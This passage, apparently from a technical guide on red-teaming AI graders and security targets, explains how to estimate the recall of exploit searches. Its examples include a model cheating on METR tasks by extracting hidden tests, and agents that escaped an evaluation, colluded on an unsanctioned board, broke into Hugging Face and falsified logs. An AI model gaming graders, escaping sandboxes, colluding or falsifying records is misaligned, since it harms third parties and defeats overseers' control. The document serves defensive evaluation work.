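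Supervised fine-tuning can also fall short. On explaining errors in code, it stayed well below the hidden level even with high-quality examples, probably because the hidden ability came from reinforcement learning. The developer should try both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning and use the higher result. Reinforcement learning after fine-tuning on mediocre examples often worked faster than reinforcement learning alone, so this combination suits an exploit search where the only examples come from weaker exploiters.

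### What a good score supports

Even if the exploiter had found all 20 planted types, its recall on similar exploits could still be as low as 86% at the 95% confidence level. That result would justify confidence about exploits of the same kinds and difficulty, at the same budget and with the same access to the grader. It would provide little evidence about a kind of exploit that the colleague never thought to plant. Recovering a locked ability is even narrower evidence, because it shows only that the elicitation works on abilities the model already has.

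A low score is easier to interpret than a high one. An exploiter that misses half of the planted exploits has probably missed natural exploits of the same kinds, even if its results no longer improve with more compute and a second exploiter gets similar results. The developer should improve it, then measure recall again on planted exploits that nobody has used for tuning.

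## Did earlier exploiters find what stronger models found later?

In a retrospective check, a developer treats the exploits that a later, stronger model found in a target as the known set, and compares them with what an earlier exploiter found in the same target. Unlike planted exploits, these were in the target all along and nobody designed them for the test. The result comes too late to help with the first decision, but it shows how far one real search fell short of the next generation, which neither planted exploits nor repeat counts can show.

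### A fair comparison

1. Freeze the target and the earlier list. The developer saves the exact version of the suite that the older exploiter searched, along with its exploits, scaffold and budget. If the developer repairs the suite first, as curl's maintainers did between tools, the two lists won't overlap.
2. Run the newer exploiter on the frozen copy without showing it the earlier list.
3. Match the exploit types blind. Someone who doesn't know which exploiter found what applies the one-repair rule to the pooled list.
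4. Divide the number of newer finds that were already on the older list by the total number of newer finds. This is the older exploiter's recall.
5. Rerun the older model with the newer scaffold and budget, then calculate its recall again.

The last step separates the newer model's contribution from that of its scaffold and budget. Leaks between the two searches can also distort the result. If the old exploits have become public, they may be in the newer model's training data, which would raise the overlap. The older model should also not be given hints from the newer list during the rerun.

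The developer with the coding suite has already done most of this. The previous exploiter's model is the old model from the scaffold comparison, which found 13 exploit types in 1,000 runs with the new scaffold. Twelve of them are among the main exploiter's 18, so the old model's recall is 67%, with a 95% interval of about 44% to 84%. With the old scaffold it had found only nine types, so its recall was at most 50%. The same model therefore found at least three of the types it had missed, with only a better scaffold or better luck.

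Even an exact copy of the main exploiter wouldn't reach 100% recall. If the compute curve's trend holds, a second batch of 1,000 runs would find about three new types. The two batches are interchangeable, so the second should also miss about three of the first 18, for a recall of 83%. The old model is therefore 33 points below perfect recall but only about 17 points below an exploiter as strong as the main one. A developer can measure this baseline by running the newer exploiter twice.

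### Three kinds of miss

The old model still missed six of the 18 types after the rerun. The developer can sort such misses by what it takes to get the older model to see the exploit:

- It finds the exploit with more budget, such as more runs, longer runs or further work on the scaffold. The first search was too small, and the developer could have fixed that at the time.
- It never finds the exploit but recognises it when shown. The model had the necessary knowledge, but the search went to the wrong places or asked the wrong questions.
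- It doesn't recognise the exploit even when shown. Only a stronger or differently trained model could have reported it, though the older one might have hit on it by accident, since a grader pays out whether or not the model understands why.

For the six misses in the example, the developer could start by giving the old model about 3,200 runs. The ladder test suggested that this would be enough to reach 18 types if the old model only searches more slowly. The developer would then show the old model whatever it still hadn't found.

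Whether an exploiter finds the flaw depends on how much the developer shows it. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* reports that models that had mostly failed when shown only the vulnerable function could reproduce the flaw once they had a precise description of how it worked. A developer who tested only with the function would conclude that the models lacked the ability, while one who tested only with the description would attribute any failure to the search for the flaw.

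The developer should therefore fix the hint in advance. A reasonable hint would show the relevant part of the grader and ask whether any submission could pass without doing the work. The test also needs repaired versions as controls, to catch false alarms like those in AISLE's test of small models.

### Two large jumps in software

The best-known jump between two model generations was in finding Firefox bugs. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos finds 271 Firefox flaws*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 led to fixes for 22 security-sensitive bugs in Firefox 148, and Mythos Preview then led to fixes for 271 in Firefox 150. If Mythos would also have found the first 22, Opus 4.6 found 22 of 293 bugs, a recall of 7.5%.

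That figure probably far understates what Opus 4.6 can find. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits both more capable models and better ways of using them. After fixing a first set of bugs that Anthropic sent in February, Mozilla built its own scaffold on top of its fuzzing systems. Engineers watched Opus 4.6 work, tuned the prompts, then ran many jobs in parallel, each on a single file. Even at this small scale, Opus 4.6 found what Mozilla calls an impressive number of unknown vulnerabilities. The whole pipeline was ready when Mythos arrived, so Mythos had a better scaffold and probably a much larger budget than the search behind the 22 fixes.

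Mozilla's April totals give some idea of what other methods were still finding. It fixed 423 security bugs that month: the 271, 41 reported by outsiders, and 111 others found internally. Roughly a third of the 111, or about 37 bugs, came from the same pipeline with models other than Mythos, and another third came from techniques such as fuzzing. Neither figure measures recall, because Mozilla doesn't report how much effort went into each method or which bugs more than one method found.

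At least some of the missed bugs were already in the code during every earlier search. Mozilla's published sample includes bugs that were 15 and 20 years old, and one that fuzzers had missed for years even though it takes only a very small test page to trigger. Low severity doesn't explain the gap either, since Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 bugs high. But it bases that rating on crash symptoms, usually without building a working attack. Mozilla could settle much of the question by running Opus 4.6 through the current pipeline on the code from before the fixes.

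In *Myths in R2Land*, the maintainer of radare2, a toolkit for analysing compiled programs, describes a similar experience (pancake, 2026). The maintainer got early access to Daybreak, OpenAI's security programme, and fixed every bug it had reported. Later in the year, Anthropic's OSS Scanner sent 372 reports on the project, which has over a million lines of code. The maintainer could test every report and spotted no false positives.

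The overlap is again zero by construction, and without the number of Daybreak bugs, nobody can calculate even a rough recall like the one for Firefox. Some of the 372 may also have been in code added after the first search. The maintainer gives the scanner's private scaffold much of the credit and thinks a prompt written with another company's model also helped. The case is good evidence that an empty to-do list didn't mean the program was nearly free of bugs, but poor evidence of how much the newer model contributed.

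The 372 reports may also cover fewer than 372 exploit types, since one underlying mistake can cause several crashes. Anthropic's suggested patches often fixed a symptom instead of the root cause and left similar bugs nearby.

The newer list was also incomplete. The maintainer used several other models to follow up on the reports, and one report could lead to another four bugs. The list grew to roughly 1,500 findings, although that includes duplicates and problems that would need a broader redesign. Recall measured against the original 372 would have ignored everything that both searches missed. For this reason, a retrospective check usually overstates the share of all exploits that the older exploiter found. Capture–recapture has the same bias when two methods favour the same easy finds.

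### Nine bugs that Mythos had found

*Will It Mythos?* (I've done some things, 2026) is a small benchmark that avoids the problem of repaired targets by using code from just before each fix. A programmer collected nine bugs that Anthropic had credited to Mythos and had other models search for them. The programmer told each model which file to examine, but not what to look for, and let it read the rest of the project.

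| Model | Bugs found | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4 of 9 | one run per bug |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 4 of 9 | one run per bug |
| DeepSeek V4 | 4 of 9 | one run per bug |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4 of 9 | one run per bug, in Claude Code |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 4 of 9 | one run per bug |
| Gemma 4 (mixture-of-experts version) | 4 of 9 | extra attempts after crashes |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 2 of 4 | stopped after spending $100 |

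Four out of nine is a recall of 44%, with a 95% interval of 19% to 73%. The sample is too small for the ties to show which model is best, and the programmer warns that it proves nothing.

Some of the misses clearly came from too few attempts. While the programmer was trying to fix two failed runs of Gemma 4, the model found a hard bug that only Opus had found before. In later tests, a larger version of Gemma 4 found four bugs consistently and two more occasionally. After those tests, only Mythos had found the remaining three of the nine bugs. Together, the other models had found six of the nine, a recall of 67% with an interval of 35% to 88%.

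The programmer added a bug to the benchmark only if Opus 4.7 could identify and understand it when pointed straight at it. This excludes the most worrying misses, where the model can't recognise a bug even when shown it. The nine bugs therefore help separate misses that more attempts would fix from misses that need a better search, but they don't help identify misses that need a stronger model.

The choice of bugs also makes Mythos look better by comparison, because it scores 100% by definition and any bug that GPT-5.5 could find but Mythos couldn't is left out. That doesn't affect recall, which measures only how much of the newer list an older exploiter would have found. A bigger problem is that these models are mostly Mythos's contemporaries, and none had its scaffold, which Anthropic hasn't described in detail. The programmer also tried full coding agents, which found no more bugs than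 models with a basic set of tools. But those agents didn't necessarily have a debugger or a fuzzer, and Mythos may have had both.

### Cheating on METR's tasks

There is less retrospective evidence on graders. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks and detected more cheating than it had for any public model run with its ReAct scaffold. METR defines cheating as improving a score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one case, Sol used intermediate submissions to learn about hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

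The exploits were common enough that Sol's measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR scored them. The horizon at a 50% success rate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded those runs, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considers none of the three estimates robust.

Earlier models had used at least one broadly similar route. According to a machine-written summary of METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026), at least 16% of successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more involved cheating, and agents had searched for hidden test cases. A team listing kinds of cheating would therefore have included "gets at the hidden tests" before Sol. Under the one-repair rule, though, two ways of getting at hidden tests are separate exploit types if they need separate repairs. METR's account of Sol doesn't count types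 or match its routes to those of earlier models, so it can't be used to calculate recall.

Sol may also have cheated at a higher rate because it used known exploits more often, without finding many new ones. METR adds that the scaffold's prompts and the wording of the tasks can change the rate. OpenAI also saw cheating in its own tests and, according to R&D World, acknowledged "instances of the model cheating on tasks" in its system card.

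METR would worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less often, because it might have learned to avoid detection. So if a newer exploiter adds nothing to the earlier list of exploits, the list may be nearly complete, or the auditor may no longer recognise what the newer exploiter does.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the attack mainly to an internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol.

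Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that, before the breach, OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the behaviour began more than two months before the breach. Both articles rely on OpenAI's own report, so they aren't independent confirmation.

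It is unclear whether the earlier incidents used the same routes. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined the attack on OpenAI's premises, but the earlier incidents from training were outside its scope. A broad description of the behaviour was on record before July, but nobody outside OpenAI can match individual exploits from the earlier incidents to those in the attack.

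If the exploits did match, this would be a failure to act on a known problem, not a failure of recall. A developer who counted this as a miss might conclude that they needed a better exploiter, when they needed to fix what the last one had found. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) also claims that the company's production guardrails would have flagged the incident as unsafe, which suggests that the means to detect it already existed.

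Other parts of the incident would probably not have appeared in an ordinary exploit search, because even a thousand isolated runs of a model wouldn't show what the same number could do by cooperating. OpenAI had meant to isolate its agents from each other, but about 1,200 of them communicated through an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 joined the attack. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. Wijk and colleagues judge that the group reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone.

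The agents that started looking for ways to cheat had usually received an impossible task by mistake. A model would have less reason to look for cheats on solvable tasks, so the developer with the coding suite could include a few tasks it knows to be impossible. It could also let some of its exploiters share notes.

Within hours of setting up the board, the agents could produce the required answers without solving their tasks. They kept going because they wrongly believed the scorer would also check how they got the answers. An exploit search that stopped each run at its first success would have recorded the shortcut and missed everything that followed. The agents also falsified some recorded actions in about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, so a retrospective check should match exploits using logs that the agents can't alter.

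One of the investigators titled her account on Planned Obsolescence *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, so expert expectations evidently can't replace a saved list of what earlier exploiters found.

### Defences that looked strong at first

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) covers twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The first evaluations of these defences had found few successful attacks, but stronger attacks adapted to the defences later got past them. The same had happened earlier with defences for image classifiers.

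This comes closer to a controlled comparison than the Firefox or radare2 cases, because the later attackers tested defences that earlier evaluators had already judged. But the later team changed the method and the effort rather than just waiting for a stronger model, so many of the original misses were probably avoidable at the time. Success rates also don't show how many of the later attacks someone had already listed.

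None of the public cases follows the whole procedure:

| Case | Same target for both searches | Older model rerun with newer set-up | Finds matched individually | Grade as a retrospective check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox | No, Mozilla fixed the early finds | Only in an early version | No | Weak |
| radare2 | No, the maintainer fixed the early finds | No | No | Weak |
| *Will It Mythos?* | Yes | No | Yes | Closest, but only nine bugs |
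| GPT-5.6 Sol | Mostly | Same scaffold | No | Fair for rates, weak for exploit types |
| Hugging Face | No | No | Not publicly | Weak |
| Twelve defences | Yes | No, the attacks changed | No | Fair |

### When the earlier list held up

In Firefox, too, earlier finds anticipated later attacks. Security researchers had reported several ways to escape the browser's sandbox (the restricted process that displays web pages), all of which tampered with the same kind of shared object. Instead of fixing each one, Mozilla changed the design to freeze these objects by default. Mozilla later found in its logs many attempts by AI models to escape this way, which the new design had stopped. A few old reports had been enough to identify the problem and lead to a general fix that also worked against a much stronger searcher.

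Mozilla's experience also suggests that a list of kinds of bugs stays closer to complete as models improve than a list of individual bugs does. Help Net Security reports that an elite human researcher could have found every bug Mozilla had seen from Mythos. By this account, the newer model found many more bugs, but of familiar kinds. For a coding suite, that would favour removing a whole kind of exploit over repairing single tasks.

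The earlier tools also seemed to have missed little in curl when Mythos searched the code in May, though later searches found more. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* contrasts that result with the opposite pattern at Firefox and Palo Alto Networks, a security company, and concludes there isn't enough data to decide between them.

Selective publication probably makes such disagreements harder to resolve. A company that finds hundreds of bugs with a new model has good reason to publicise the result, as does the vendor selling the model, but a team whose new exploiter finds nothing new has little reason to write about it. Suppose ten developers run fair retrospective checks, and eight get a recall of 90% while two get 30%. The average is 78%, but if only the two surprising results are published, everyone else will see 30%. *Will It Mythos?* has some of this bias because it uses bugs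 that Anthropic chose to publicise.

For graders, the public record may be biased in the opposite direction. A developer has good reason not to disclose exploits that its own search missed, since they may cast doubt on a model it has already trained. The public record is therefore a poor source for estimating typical recall in either field, and a developer's own frozen suites are much better.

### Turning recall into a margin

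A developer can use past recall to estimate how many exploits its current search has missed. If the main exploiter compares with the next generation as the old model compares with it, its 18 types are 67% of what the next exploiter will find:

expected finds of the next exploiter = current finds / recall = 18 / 0.67 = 27

The margin is then nine types. The interval for recall is 44% to 84%, which implies a total of about 22 to 41 types and a margin of 4 to 23.

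The developer may already know some of these nine extra types. Its three searches have found 23 types between them, including five that the main exploiter missed. The next exploiter's nine could include anywhere from none to all of those five, so on the central estimate the developer should allow for four to nine unknown types.

The old model's thirteenth type, which the main exploiter missed, is one of those five. The second method also found it, so the total remains 23, but the main exploiter's miss shows that a stronger exploiter can miss things a weaker one found. *Beyond Fable*, by the security consultancy SRLabs, reports a similar result in security work, where the small Gemma 4 made three genuine finds that much larger models had missed. SRLabs credits its prompts, which divided the work into six narrow tasks. Old exploiters are therefore worth keeping and rerunning, especially since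 they are usually cheap.

The estimate of 27 types is slightly high, because the next exploiter may miss some of the current 18. The main exploiter found 18 types and the old model found 13. At the same ratio, the next exploiter would find about 25. A target optimizer two generations ahead needs a larger margin, since dividing 18 by 0.67 twice gives about 40 types.

The margin also assumes that the next exploiter makes another 1,000 runs. A training run makes far more attempts, so the developer needs a further allowance from the compute curve. Simply adding the two could count some exploits twice, because a stronger model may find with 1,000 runs some of what the current one would find with 25,000. A developer who cares mainly about severity should calculate recall separately for exploits that earn full marks for no work, because an older exploiter could have a recall of 67% overall and still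 have missed all of these.

### Why the next generation may be different

Recall can change even if each generation of attacker adds the same number of types. The three attackers on the ladder found 8, 13 and 18 types, and a fourth on the same line would find 23. If each attacker found everything the weaker ones had found, recall would be 8/13, 13/18 and 18/23, or 62%, 72% and 78%. Extending the ladder gives five more types, on the assumption that each generation adds the same number. The recall calculation gives nine, on the assumption that each adds the same proportion. Three results are too few to tell which assumption is right.

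The jump in capability from one model generation to the next also varies in size. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model can build attacks, into a single index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, while GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. A developer that based its margin on a smaller jump could easily have set it too low for Mythos. A developer that divides by recall assumes the next jump will be the same size as the one between the two exploiters it tested, so it should at least compare the gap in benchmark scores between those two with the gap it expects for the next release.

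Once the developer removes the 23 known types, the main exploiter's recall will probably be lower than 67%, because the remaining types are harder to find. A new ability can also introduce exploits that no earlier model could have found, as when the traffic agents suddenly learned to stop on the ramp.

A single recall figure is therefore a poor basis for a forecast. After several generations, a developer could use the lowest recall it has measured instead of the latest. If that were 50%, the margin on 18 types would be 18 instead of nine. Saving a frozen copy of the suite with each exploiter's list and settings takes little effort, and a team that repairs the suite without first saving a copy can't run the check later.
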